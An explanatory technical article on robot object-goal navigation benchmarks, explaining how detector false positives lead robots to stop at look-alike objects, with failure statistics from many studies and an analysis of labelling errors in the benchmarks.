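# False object detections in robot navigation: how they mislead the navigation policy and how to make it robust

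## How a robot searches a building for an object

Object-goal navigation, usually shortened to ObjectNav, is the task of finding an object of a named category, such as a bed, in a building the robot has never entered, and stopping beside it. Household robots need this ability because they have to reach a cup or a bed before they can fetch the cup or strip the bed. The robot starts with no map and no list of what the building holds. It has a camera and a vision model, called the detector here, that labels the objects in each picture. The robot relies on these labels, so if the detector labels a sofa "bed", the robot may drive to the sofa, stop, and report success.

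### The rules

Two working groups wrote most of the rules for this task. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang et al., 2018) covers navigation in general, and *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan et al., 2020) settles the details for objects. In each search, or "episode", the robot starts at a random spot and receives the name of an object category to find. At every step it receives a colour image and a depth image, together called RGB-D. The depth image gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The robot also receives its pose, which is its position and heading relative to the starting point.

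The robot then picks one move from a short list. In *VLFM* (Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues, 2023), it can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt its camera 30 degrees up or down, or stop. It has a limit of 500 steps. A full turn on the spot takes twelve steps, and a robot that never turned could cover at most 125 m.

The stop move matters most for false detections. Some earlier work ended an episode and counted it a success as soon as the robot came close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues advised against this, because a robot could then succeed by passing a bed by chance without recognising it. Under their rule, the robot must end the search itself, and only its position when it stops counts. The search succeeds if that position is within 1 m of any bed. A robot that stops anywhere else or never stops fails, with no second attempt.

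Batra and colleagues added that the object should be visible from the stopping point, although the usual test lets an imaginary camera turn to face it. The benchmark's builders compute the acceptable standing points in advance from hand-made labels of the objects in each building. A bed that the labellers overlooked has no such points, so a robot that stops beside it fails. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a human tester steered through 100 searches in one collection of buildings and scored 85% under the standard rule, but 97% when stops with the target in view also counted. The looser rule also accepts stops that were merely too far away, so labelling mistakes don't explain the whole 12-point difference. Even so, any ObjectNav results table counts some successful searches as failures.

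### How researchers score a set of searches

The success rate is the share of searches that succeed. It takes no account of how long the robot wandered, so Anderson and colleagues proposed a second measure, Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \operatorname{mean}\left(S \times \frac{L}{\max(L,\ P)}\right)$$

The mean covers all searches, including failures. For each search, $S$ is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, $L$ is the length of the shortest path to the nearest object of the right category, and $P$ is the length of the path the robot took.

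*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compares three navigation systems searching for a couch in a real home. All three started from the same point, 8.1 m from the couch by the shortest route. One reached it with a score of 0.74, which means it drove about 11 m. Another took a detour through the kitchen and scored 0.33, which means it drove roughly 25 m. The third bumped into things too often and scored 0. If one robot had made all three runs, its success rate would be 67% and its SPL would be (0.74 + 0.33 + 0) / 3, or about 0.36.

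Some properties of SPL matter for the remedies. Batra and colleagues point out that turning on the spot adds nothing to the path length, so a robot can look around without lowering its SPL, though it does use up steps. A robot that starts near one chair but goes to a distant one still succeeds, with a low SPL. Scores from different sets of buildings are not comparable, because the same detour lowers SPL less when the shortest path is long.

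### The simulated buildings

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, usually in Habitat, which renders camera views from inside three-dimensional scans of real buildings. Studies repeatedly use the same three collections of scans.

*Gibson Env* (Xia, 2018) introduced Gibson, which contains scans of 572 buildings. The ObjectNav test that Yokoyama and colleagues ran on it has 1,000 searches in only five of them. Matterport3D, or MP3D, covers 90 indoor spaces, including homes, offices and churches. Crowd workers painted labels onto 50,811 objects in its scans, according to *Matterport3D* (2017). HM3D is the largest of the three, with 1,000 buildings according to *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*. Its standard test has 2,000 searches in 20 of them.

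In HM3D, the robot searches for one of six objects: a chair, bed, potted plant, toilet, television or couch. MP3D has 21 target categories, including chair, stool, sofa and "seating" as four separate targets, and both cabinet and chest of drawers. A detector would probably confuse these similar categories far more often than a toilet and a television. This may be one reason scores on MP3D are much lower, although its buildings are also harder in other ways.

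HM3D also has more than one version. AI Habitat's *Habitat Matterport 3D Semantics Dataset* page lists release 0.1 of the object labels as the one used in a 2022 competition and offers release 0.2 for current use. Papers also report results on an "HM3D v1" and an "HM3D v2" test. The version matters, since one recent system succeeds in 63.2% of searches on v1 and 79.1% on v2.

### The map-building design

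Many current systems descend from the design in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020). The design is modular, with separate components for perception, mapping, choosing where to search, and driving. If the target is a bed, the system does the following at each step:

1. It segments the colour image. A network called Mask R-CNN, which learned from a large collection of everyday photographs, outlines each object it finds and gives the outline (the "mask") a category.

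2. It places the labels in space. The depth image turns every pixel into a point at a known distance from the camera, and each point carries the category of the mask it fell in. With the robot's pose, the system works out where in the building the points lie, and sorts them into small cubes, or voxels.

3. It flattens the voxels into a semantic map. This is a stack of top-down grids with cells 5 cm on a side. One grid marks obstacles and another the explored area, and there is one more for each object category. Adding up each column of voxels over its height fills in the cells, so a bed becomes a bed-shaped patch in the "bed" grid. The system merges each new view into the map from earlier steps.

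4. It chooses a long-term goal, a place on the map to head for. If the "bed" grid is empty, a small neural network picks a spot where a bed is likely, given the rooms and furniture seen so far, and picks again every 25 steps. If the "bed" grid has any non-zero cell, the network plays no part and the goal is simply every non-zero cell.

5. It plans a path to the goal around the mapped obstacles, takes the first move, and plans again at the next step.

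In step 2, small mistakes in the image can become large ones on the map. If a mask extends a few pixels past the edge of a chair, those pixels may belong to a wall several metres behind it, and a stray patch of "chair" appears there. Chaplot and colleagues therefore trained a second network to clean up the map. That network deals with ragged edges, but not with a whole, cleanly outlined sofa that the detector has given the wrong name. Under the rule in step 4, such a mislabelled patch can redirect the search immediately.

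The system won the 2020 Habitat ObjectNav competition with a success rate of 25.3%, compared with 18.8% for the runner-up. On Gibson, with six easier categories, it reached 54.4%. Those results have since been surpassed, but the basic design is still used. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the same sequence of detector, semantic map, goal policy and planner, tried alternatives for each part, and reached 85.3% on Gibson. Human experts working from the same camera views reached 98%.

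### What newer modular systems changed

The original detector had a fixed list of categories. Newer systems mostly use an open-vocabulary detector, which takes the target's name as text and so can look for objects outside any preset list. They also tend to replace the learned goal policy with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in both images and text. Such systems are called "zero-shot" because they need no training on ObjectNav itself.

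The system of Yokoyama and colleagues became a template for these systems. It marks the frontiers on its map, the boundaries between explored and unexplored space. A VLM scores how well each camera image matches a sentence such as "Seems like there is a bed ahead", and the system writes the score onto the part of the map that the image covers. The robot then heads for the frontier with the highest score. The system uses YOLOv7 to detect targets in common categories, where it did better, and the open-vocabulary Grounding DINO for the rest. After a detection by either model, a segmentation model outlines the object, the system uses the depth image to find the object's nearest point, and the robot drives there and stops.

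Recent systems still use this cycle. *ViTL* (2026) updates the map, chooses a frontier and drives to it, again with a version of YOLOv7. *Have You Seen It Clearly?* (2026) pairs an open-vocabulary detector with a lightweight segmentation model. *DRIVE-Nav* (2026) compares recent systems in a table with separate columns for the detector, the segmentation model and the reasoning model, which reflects how interchangeable these parts have become.

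The two HM3D scores quoted above are for *Frontier-as-Token* (Shi and Ding, 2026). The system shows a VLM the camera image and a map of numbered frontiers, and the VLM picks a frontier. The VLM also checks close-up crops of a suspected target, and the robot stops only after enough evidence has built up over several steps. Much of the recent work is on this stopping rule.

### End-to-end policies and general-purpose models

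The main alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single neural network that maps camera images and the goal directly to movements. It has no hand-programmed map or stopping rule. The policy Gervet and colleagues tested condenses the images into numerical features, feeds them to a network with a running memory, and outputs a probability for each possible move, including stop. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in simulation and then from 150 million steps of trial and error.

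Even this end-to-end policy uses a detector. A separate segmentation model first labels the image, and one of the network's inputs is the fraction of the view that the goal category fills. If the goal is a bed, a sofa mislabelled as a bed directly increases that fraction. An engineer can open a semantic map and find the sofa in the "bed" grid, but the mistake is harder to find in an end-to-end network's memory, which is not as easy to read. The two designs also perform very differently in real homes.

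Later end-to-end policies, such as *Uni-NaVid* (2024), start from a VLM that processes video, so they inherit its knowledge of what things look like. *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to direct a trained policy of this kind. The policy drives the robot and can end each stretch of driving, but only the language model can declare the whole task complete.

The highest scores now come from general-purpose models with almost no added navigation components. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues gave fourteen commercial models a plain colour camera and the basic moves, with no depth, pose, map or separate detector. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 91% of searches on HM3D v2, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% on MP3D. Their human tester scored 89% and 71%. With samples of 100 searches and only one tester, differences of two points are not meaningful, but the models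 are clearly in the human range. In such a system, a single model detects objects, decides where to explore and decides when to stop. It can still mistake one object for another, but the error can no longer be traced to a separate detector.

### Names for the errors

A detector can make two kinds of error on a single image. A false detection is a report of the target category where there is no such object. Shi and Ding, for example, mention reflective surfaces that resemble televisions. Objects of another category that regularly get the target's label, as sofas may when the target is a bed, are look-alikes. A missed detection occurs when the target is in view but the detector does not report it. Detectors attach a confidence score to each label, and the system ignores labels that score below a threshold the designer chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false detections but causes more missed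 ones.

Other errors occur in how the robot responds to a detection. A detected object that may be the target is a candidate until the robot accepts or rejects it. A false stop happens when the robot ends its search at an object that is not the target. A false reject happens when the robot detects the true target and then dismisses or abandons it. The robot can recover from a false reject, but not from a false stop, if it has enough steps left to find the same object again or another object of the same kind.

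A false detection does not always cause a false stop, because the label may disappear as the robot gets closer. Systems without an explicit detector can also stop wrongly. *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022) found that end-to-end agents trained only by trial and error issued the final action wrongly in 45% of searches in one set of simulated apartments. The paper conjectures that misrecognised objects caused many of these errors, but the figure would also include robots that recognised the right object and stopped too far away.

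Neither standard score distinguishes these cases. A robot looking for a bed gets a zero whether it stops at a sofa after ten steps or searches for 500 steps without ever seeing a bed. *GLAM* (2026) recommends that final reports also give the false stop rate.

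## How one false detection ends a search

If a robot heads for the first bed its detector reports, one mislabelled frame can make the whole search fail. *Stubborn* (Luo, Yue and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a robot looking for a bed sees a sofa in four camera frames. The detector labels the sofa correctly in the first three frames but labels it a bed in the fourth, and the robot stops. Even to a person, the sofa looks a little like a bed from that last angle, but a person would remember having just seen a sofa.

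### From the image to the stop

Suppose the same mistake happens from 3 m away in SemExp, the map-building system of Chaplot and colleagues:

1. The detector outlines the sofa cleanly and labels the outline "bed".

2. The outlined pixels get the sofa's true position in the building. Only the name is wrong.

3. The pixels land in the "bed" grid of the semantic map. A sofa measuring 2 m by 90 cm covers about 700 cells, but one would be enough.

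4. The "bed" grid now has a non-zero cell, so the robot stops exploring and the patch becomes its goal.

5. The planner drives the robot towards the patch. Eight forward moves bring it within 1 m, and it stops.

The search ends about ten steps after the bad frame, possibly with hundreds of steps unused. No component checks the label again during those ten steps. The robots that Gervet and colleagues ran in real homes used the same rule, whether or not a learned policy guided their exploration. More recently, *PSG-Nav* (2026) also describes searches in which the robot stopped at an object that resembled the target after an open-vocabulary detector gave it a high score.

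### Why later frames do not correct the map

As the robot gets closer, the detector may well start labelling the sofa correctly. In SemExp this doesn't help, because the correct label fills in the "couch" grid and leaves the "bed" grid unchanged, and the rule that sets the goal uses only the "bed" grid.

The way the map merges frames also preserves the error. Prasanna, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Matters*, surveyed object-search systems and list SemExp among those that keep the maximum:

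$$m_t = \max(m_{t-1},\ z_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the value of one cell in the "bed" grid after frame $t$, and $z_t$ is the value from the new frame alone. If one frame gives the cell 0.9 and the next nineteen give it 0, the cell stays at 0.9, whereas an average over the twenty frames would be 0.045. SemExp took its merging step from an earlier system by the same group, and *Learning to Explore using Active Neural SLAM* (2020) writes that step as a sum instead of a maximum. The total can't fall either, because the new values are never negative. Prasanna and colleagues also list a system, MOPA, that never deletes a detected object.

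A robot that rejects a candidate has to record the rejection, or the same patch will attract it again. Luo and colleagues' robot marks the rejected spot as a false positive for the rest of the search.

Overwriting each cell with the newest label would remove the stale patch only if the robot sees that area again before it stops. In the four-frame example it doesn't, because the bad frame is the last one.

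### How small error rates add up

Luo and colleagues use a simple argument to show why a detector that looks accurate on single images can still fail at navigation. Suppose a robot needs 100 actions to reach the target, and a false detection at any of the first 99 steps ends the search. Let $p$ be the chance that a frame without the target produces a false detection. The chance that one frame is clean is $1-p$. If frames are independent, the chances multiply, so the chance that $n$ frames in a row are all clean is

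$$(1-p)^n$$

The table works this out for their example and for a search that uses almost all of the 500 steps allowed.

| False detections per frame ($p$) | Chance of 99 clean frames | Chance of 499 clean frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

For a 95% chance of getting through 99 frames, the detector could make only about one false detection in 1,900 frames.

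Luo and colleagues give this as the reason 90% accuracy per frame is too low. That accuracy does not mean $p = 0.1$, because a wrong label does harm here only if it is the target's label. If the errors were spread evenly over 20 wrong categories, $p$ would be 0.005 and the chance of 99 clean frames would be 61%. Real errors are not spread evenly, though. A detector is much more likely to mistake a sofa for a bed than for a toilet.

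### Counting look-alikes instead of frames

The formula's weak point is its assumption that frames are independent. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, give the example of a robot standing still in front of a static scene. Its detector will give nearly the same output for every image, so after the first few, more images add no information. A moving robot has a milder version of this problem. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER*, note that consecutive frames of one candidate are often nearly identical.

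At the same average error rate, far more searches can avoid false detections if those detections are clustered. For example, if ten searches of 99 frames each contain ten false detections in total, $p$ is about 0.01. If the detections were independent, around 37% of the searches would have none. If all ten come from one sofa in one building, nine searches have none and the tenth almost certainly fails.

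False positives seem to cluster on particular objects. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026), a real robot searched for each of eleven targets six times. False positives ended 15 of the 66 searches, including five of the six for the projector.

Counting the look-alikes the robot meets before the target is therefore more useful than counting frames. If it meets $k$ of them, and each has a chance $q$ of ending the search, it gets past them all with probability $(1-q)^k$. This still assumes that the objects fool the detector independently, which is more reasonable than assuming the same of frames, although a detector fooled by one sofa would probably be fooled by an identical one.

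Wu and colleagues measured something close to $q$. They counted how often the robot accepted a wrong object that the detector had already proposed as the target, when the detector alone decided. It accepted 79.2% of sofas proposed as beds, 70.6% of stools proposed as chairs and 64.8% of sinks proposed as toilets. For all other confusions together, the rate was 46.3%. At 46.3%, a robot would get past two such candidates 29% of the time and past three only 15%. The sofa figure excludes sofas that the detector never proposes as beds, which carry no risk, so $q$ for sofas in general is lower than 79.2%.

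The number of viewpoints also matters, because a robot that circles a sofa is more likely to see it from an angle that misleads the detector. Under SemExp's rule, one false detection from such an angle ends the search.

Even a short route can pass several false detections. Prasanna and colleagues sent a simulated robot along the shortest path to the target and counted how often its map showed the target category where there was no such object. With a map that keeps only the newest label, this happened 5.81, 3.04 and 2.11 times per search for the three detectors tested. The robot didn't turn towards these false patches, but it declared the target found if its path came within 1 m of one. With the worst detector, 67% of searches ended this way. When a learned policy chose the route, the figure rose to 82%, probably because the policy took longer routes and could drive towards the false patches.

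If the risk comes mainly from look-alikes, shortening the search should lower it. *ScheNav* (2026) varied the guidance a robot received for reaching its goal. Committing to a wrong object accounted for 16.3% of failures when the robot had a rough map sketch, 62.1% when it knew only the direction, and 74.1% when it had no guidance. These results are consistent with the look-alike explanation but don't prove it, because the percentages are shares of failures rather than of all searches, and they include cases where the robot chose the wrong object of the right category.

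### Wasted detours

In *Decide Before You Move* (2026), the robot's last estimate of the target's position was wrong or missing in 115 of 600 searches, and the robot stopped in the wrong place in 72 of those.

A robot that drives to a false candidate and then rejects it loses time and distance. The loss can be very small. In one search for a sofa that Wu and colleagues describe, a false candidate appeared at step 34, and by step 37 a closer view had shown that it was a bed. They also compared several ways of approaching an uncertain candidate, which added between 1.69 m and 2.84 m to the path on average. If the shortest route to the target is 8 m, an extra 2.84 m lowers the SPL of a successful search from 1 to 0.74. A false candidate at the far end of a building wastes more, since driving 10 m there and 10 m back takes 80 forward moves out of the 500 steps.

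### Misdirected exploration

Wrong labels could also do harm before any candidate appears, even if the mislabelled object looks nothing like the target. Exploration policies are supposed to use the objects seen so far as clues, so a cabinet mislabelled as a refrigerator might draw the robot towards an office as if it were a kitchen.

Luo and colleagues tested how much SemExp's exploration depended on such clues. With ground-truth perception, meaning perfect labels from the simulator, SemExp succeeded in 56.5% of searches. They then shuffled the semantic channels at random, so that the grid for beds might take the place of the grid for toilets, and success fell only to 54.7%. In another run, they gave the wrong goal category to the component that chooses where to search, so that a robot looking for a table explored as if it were looking for a toilet. It still succeeded in 55.0% of searches.

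SemExp apparently made little use of the labels to decide where to look, since scrambling them should otherwise have hurt it badly. Wrong labels could therefore hardly misdirect it, and its gain from perfect labels must have come almost entirely from avoiding false detections of the target. A separate comparison by Luo and colleagues supports this. They counted how often a robot got the target into view, whether or not the robot recognised it. SemExp did so 58% of the time, the same as a simple method that ignores labels and heads for frontiers.

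Some evidence suggests that the labels do help. When Chaplot and colleagues trained a version of SemExp without the semantic map, its success rate on Gibson was 48.8%, compared with 54.4% for the full system. This result and Luo and colleagues' may both be right, because Luo and colleagues used the larger MP3D buildings and scrambled the labels of a trained policy instead of training a new one without them. Their failure analysis of SemExp used 200 searches. If the shuffling test was about as large, chance alone could move each score by seven points either way, enough to hide a modest benefit. In Gervet and colleagues' trials in real homes, SemExp's exploration policy succeeded in 90% of 60 searches and label-free exploration in 80%, but a difference of six searches is too small to settle the matter.

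The finding may not carry over to current systems, in which a VLM or language model guides the search. In *Exploring the Reliability of Foundation Model-Based Frontier Selection* (2024), three systems with the same detector had nearly identical detection errors, but the new method made fewer exploration errors than one of its rivals. So the choice of where to look affects results in such systems. Whether wrong labels can spoil that choice depends on the design. The system of Yokoyama and colleagues compares whole camera images with a sentence about the target, so shuffling the detector's labels would not change its exploration. But the VLM could make the same mistake as the detector and give the direction of the sofa a high score for "bed". Other systems use the labels directly. The robot in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* chooses rooms by the objects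 it has detected, and when it searched for a fridge, the objects on the kitchen side eventually outweighed those in the laboratory. A few wrong labels could presumably have reversed that. Nobody seems to have published a shuffling test on a VLM-guided robot.

### Why a missed detection usually does less damage

Stopping at a false detection ends the episode, but after a missed detection the robot keeps moving and may see the target more clearly in the next view.

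Misses are also less likely to make a search fail, because the detector has to miss the target in every view, while one false detection is enough. Suppose the detector is wrong in 30% of views, and that five views are different enough to count as independent. If the robot looks at a sofa five times and stops at the first "bed" label, the chance of at least one false detection is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. If it looks at a real bed five times, the chance of missing it every time is $0.3^5$, or 0.2%. In Prasanna and colleagues' shortest-path test, the detector that added 5.81 false targets to the map per search left out a real one 0.08 times per search.

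This advantage has limits because misses also cluster around certain kinds of objects. *StopWatch* (2026) found that its vision model reported beds and couches reliably but often failed to report small or thin objects such as hangers, bottles and books. More views of a hanger may not help if the model rarely recognises hangers. When *HM3D-OVON* (2024) tested a trained policy on object categories increasingly unlike those in its training, failures in which the robot ignored the target rose from 2.6% to 16.8%.

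A robot may also never return to the room where it missed the target, because the map marks that room as explored. To address this, the system in *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) stores earlier views and rescans them when it has nowhere left to explore. It rescanned views in 6.1% of searches, and 41.4% of those scans produced a new place to go.

Wu and colleagues argue that raising the detector's confidence threshold works badly for look-alikes, even though a miss does less harm than a false detection. Detectors often report these objects with high confidence, so a higher threshold removes true targets before it removes look-alikes such as sofas.

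Rejecting a true detection also does more harm as the steps run out. If the robot rejects a real bed at step 50, it has time to find it again, but if it does so at step 490, the search fails, as it would after a false stop. Luo and colleagues' robot checks candidates only if it first detects them within 200 steps. After that, it drives to whatever the detector reports and stops there.

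## How many failures false detections cause in simulation

Researchers measure the effect of false detections in two ways. They either record the cause of each failed search, or replace the detector with ground-truth perception, rerun the searches and see how much the success rate rises. By either measure, false detections are a major problem for most systems with a separate detector. The size of the problem varies widely between studies, partly because researchers count differently and partly because the simulator's own labels contain mistakes.

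### Sorting failures by cause

In an early count published in 2022, Luo and colleagues sorted the failures in MP3D buildings of SemExp and EEAux, an end-to-end policy that won the 2021 Habitat competition. They did the same for EEAux with ground-truth perception.

| Cause of failure | SemExp | EEAux | EEAux with ground-truth perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detection | 47.7% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
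| Missed detection | 2.7% | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Looping, getting trapped or not finding the target | 29.7% | 36.1% | 48.6% |
| Target on another floor | 12.6% | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| Other | 7.2% | 21.9% | 41.7% |

The third row adds up three of their categories. False detection was the largest single category for both systems when they used their own detectors. It was also far more common than missed detection, by about 18 to 1 for SemExp.

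The table doesn't establish that SemExp was more easily misled than EEAux. SemExp ran only 200 searches and EEAux only 300 with each kind of perception, so the margin of error is 9 points either way on the 47.7% and 6 points on the 35.3%. SemExp also searched for only six kinds of object, because its public version supports no others.

Luo and colleagues' own robot combines evidence from several frames before it accepts a candidate, yet false detections still caused 45.1% of its failures. The extra checking may still have helped, because the share of failures due to one cause rises when another cause becomes less common, and this robot almost never went round in loops, which caused 10.8% of SemExp's failures.

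For the same reason, false detections can cause a larger share of failures while ending a smaller share of all searches. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,000 Gibson searches by hand and judged 880 successful. Detector mistakes caused 68 of the 120 failures, or 57%. In the others, the robot got trapped (17), ran out of steps before it had explored everywhere (15), went to the wrong floor (11), kept exploring after it had found the target (7) or had a faulty map (2). The 57% share is higher than either of the 2022 figures, but those 68 failures were only 6.8% of all searches. EEAux succeeded in only 23.7% of its searches, so false detections ended about 27% of all its searches.

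The most common mistake in Wang and colleagues' count was labelling a bed as a sofa. This is a false detection if the robot is looking for a sofa, but a missed detection if it is looking for a bed. The count doesn't separate the two, so the 68 failures may include both.

Other studies define their categories differently. *CovNav* (2026) attributes 45.5% of failures on Gibson, 52.3% on HM3D v1 and 48.8% on HM3D v2 to perception. This category combines false stops with searches that timed out because the detector missed the target. The percentages exclude some failures that the paper calls anomalous. *PSG-Nav* reports the two errors separately. On HM3D, the robot stopped at the wrong object in 37.5% of failures and came near the target without recognising it in 22.3%.

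Automatic sorting is more consistent, but it can hide false detections. *GG-Nav* (2026) uses a program that applies five rules in order and classifies each failure by the first rule that fits. Under the first rule, a run is an exploration failure if the target never entered the camera's view. If a robot looking for a bed mistakes a sofa for one and stops before any bed comes into view, Luo and colleagues would call this a false detection, but the *GG-Nav* program would record an exploration failure.

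### False stops as a share of all searches

Shares of all searches are easier to interpret, and several recent papers give enough detail to work them out.

*A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) describes HiCo-Nav, a system that stopped near a wrong object in 19.7% of MP3D searches and 8.8% of HM3D searches. PreNav, the system in *Decide Before You Move*, made wrong stops in 72 of 600 searches (12%). PreNav starts with a map of the walls and large furniture, so its searches are easier than most.

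In *StopWatch*, a separate perception model reports what is in view to the navigation policy. The system failed in 703 of 2,309 searches. In 241 of these failures, it stopped after the perception model had reported a target that was not visible. In another 183, it stopped after the model had recognised a real target but underestimated its distance. Only 62 failures were timeouts that occurred because the model missed a target the robot had reached.

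The lowest figure is for a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5. It failed in 63 of 300 ObjectNav searches, and Zhou and colleagues found that five of those failures involved wrong targets.

| System | Buildings | Success rate | False stops as a share of failures | False stops as a share of all searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCo-Nav | MP3D | 48.5% | 38% | 19.7% |
| HiCo-Nav | HM3D | 61.0% | 23% | 8.8% |
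| PreNav | Gibson | 70.3% | 40% | 12.0% |
| *StopWatch* | HM3D, corrected labels | 69.6% | 34% | 10.4% |
| Opus 5.5 | HM3D and MP3D | 79% | 8% | 1.7% |

Judging by the first four rows, false stops still end roughly one search in ten, and more in MP3D. The evidence for the last row is weaker because an AI model helped sort the failures and no person independently checked its work. Even if the true number of wrong targets were three times as high, they would account for only 5% of searches.

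### Replacing the detector with perfect labels

The second method compares success with and without perfect labels from the simulator, so no one has to decide why each search failed. If success rises from 50% to 75% with the simulator's labels, the perception gap is 25 percentage points. The gap includes more than the effect of false detections, because perfect labels also remove missed detections, ragged outlines and misleading clues about where to explore.

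Prasanna and colleagues collected the perception gaps that other researchers had published. The ten gaps average 25.8 points and range from 10.0 to 52.0. All ten are positive, which is good evidence that imperfect detectors lower success. The average itself means little, because the rows cover different tasks and some are not fair comparisons even within the row:

- The 52-point gap belongs to MOPA, whose robot has to find several objects in one run. Without it, the average is 22.9.

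- PONI, a map-building system, appears twice, with a gap of 12.9 points on Gibson and 26.4 on MP3D. It also used a different detector in each.

- For Luo and colleagues' robot, the score with perfect labels covers six target categories, while the score with a real detector covers fifteen.

- For a system called ESC, nobody ran the searches with perfect labels. The table estimates that score from how often the detector made mistakes.

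Even a fair swap of the detector for perfect labels can raise success by less than the failure counts suggest, because a search that avoids detection errors can still fail in another way. With EEAux's own detector, false and missed detections together ended about 32% of searches. With perfect labels, they ended fewer than 2%. Despite this 30-point drop, success rose only about 17 points, from 23.7% to an estimated 40.4%. The remaining 13% of searches failed in other ways. The "other" category alone, which includes flaws in the scanned buildings and robots that quit for no clear reason, grew from about 17% of all searches to 25%.

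The gain also depends on how well the rest of the system works. *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 795 difficult MP3D searches. The system succeeded in 32.7% of them on its own, 50.4% when the simulator supplied perfect paths to the places the system chose, 50.8% when the simulator decided when to stop, and 80.5% with both. Perfect stopping therefore raised success by 18 points when the robot followed its own paths and by 30 points when it followed perfect ones. Some of that gain may come from stopping at targets the robot would otherwise have passed, rather than from preventing false stops, but the same logic applies to detectors. As exploration and driving improve, a given detector's mistakes should cause more failures in searches that would otherwise succeed.

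The detector's settings matter too. In one test on six target categories, PreNav scored 70.3% with the real detector and 82.5% with perfect labels, a gap of 12.2 points. Another test on the same categories used a lower confidence threshold and gave the robot less information about the furniture. There, PreNav scored 59.5% with the real detector and 81.7% with perfect labels, a gap of 22.2 points. The score with perfect labels hardly changed, so the gap widened because the score with the real detector fell.

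The gap varies even more between objects. With perfect labels, PreNav's success rose from 70% to 98% for chairs and from 2% to 40% for cups, but only from 80% to 81% for potted plants. It fell from 34% to 28% for clocks.

### Mistakes in the simulator's labels

The robot with the ordinary detector beat the robot with "perfect" labels on clocks because the test used two sets of hand-made labels that disagree. One set supplied the "perfect" labels, and the other was used to judge which stops counted as successes. In one of the five Gibson buildings, the scoring labels include a clock but the "perfect" labels do not, so the robot with "perfect" labels failed all 57 clock searches there, while the robot with the detector succeeded in 32. In another building, the "perfect" labels include two bottles that are missing from the scoring labels, so a robot that stops at either one fails.

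Zhou and colleagues show two similar cases from runs by Opus 5.5. In an HM3D building, the robot was looking for a television and stopped in front of one. The labellers had missed that television, and the nearest standing point that the benchmark accepts was almost 18 m away, so the search counted as a failure. In an MP3D building, the robot stopped beside a kitchen island with the sink in view. The benchmark includes this sink but accepts only standing points on other sides of the island. The nearest was 1.61 m away, so this search also counted as a failure.

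These cases are not rare among the failures of a strong system. The target was in view in 39 of the 63 failures that Zhou and colleagues reviewed. Some of those robots may have stopped too far away, so at most 39 stops were unfairly rejected. Wang and colleagues' manual check gives a firmer figure. Of the 141 searches that the simulator scored as failures, they judged 21 (15%) successful.

The largest audit so far, in *StopWatch* (October 2026), covers *HM3D-OVON*, a benchmark that uses HM3D buildings but has hundreds of target categories instead of six. The audit found two kinds of problem.

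The first is naming. Labellers typed in object names freely, so the same kind of object is a "couch" in one place and a "sofa" in another. The official rule accepts only the exact word, so a robot looking for a couch fails if it stops at one labelled "sofa". The benchmark's designers put synonyms of the training categories in a separate test set to see whether a robot that had learned "couch" could find a "sofa". They found that stops at the wrong object made up between 16.8% and 20.5% of one end-to-end policy's failures on each of their three test sets. Some of those stops may have been at the right kind of object under another name. *StopWatch* merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes and accepted a stop at any object in the target's class.

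The second problem is that some visible objects have no label and others have the wrong one. The team compared rendered views with the labels and removed the searches for any target that was repeatedly mislabelled in a building. This reduced the number of searches for categories absent from training by 23%, from 3,000 to 2,309.

The team measured the effect of these problems with an "expert" program that reads the labels directly and explores until it can approach the target. It succeeded in 96% of the corrected searches but only 72% of the original ones. The 24-point gap is mostly due to the program stopping at objects that count as the target under the merged classes but not under the official rule. A robot with perfect recognition would therefore probably score not much above 72% on the official test, so a score of 54% is much closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

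The corrected version keeps 905 of 1,000 searches in a six-category HM3D test, but only 1,078 of 2,195 in the standard MP3D test. Not all of the missing searches had bad labels, because the team also removed those in which the robot could not reach any standing point that the new rule accepts. Still, the loss of about half the MP3D searches is a reason to treat scores on that test with caution.

Label mistakes inflate counts of false detections and can make the perception gap too large or too small. If the simulator's labels omit a television, a correct stop there is counted as a false detection. HiCo-Nav attributes part of its 19.7% on MP3D to such cases. If the robot receives the same labels that the scorer uses, it will never stop at the unlabelled television, and the gap will be too large because it partly reflects the robot's knowledge of the labellers' mistakes. If the scorer rejects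 valid stops that the robot makes with perfect labels, the gap will be too small. In *StopWatch*, perfect labels added 18.7 points under the official rules and 22.0 under the corrected ones.

### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons are safest within a single study, when researchers change one component and keep the searches and scoring the same. PreNav's 12-point gap and EEAux's 17-point gap were each measured on one system. Even within one study, the result may hold only for the objects tested. When PreNav replaced Mask R-CNN with SAM 3, a newer detector, success rose from 59.5% to 63.3% on six categories but fell from 21.2% to 11.8% on books, bottles, clocks and cups.

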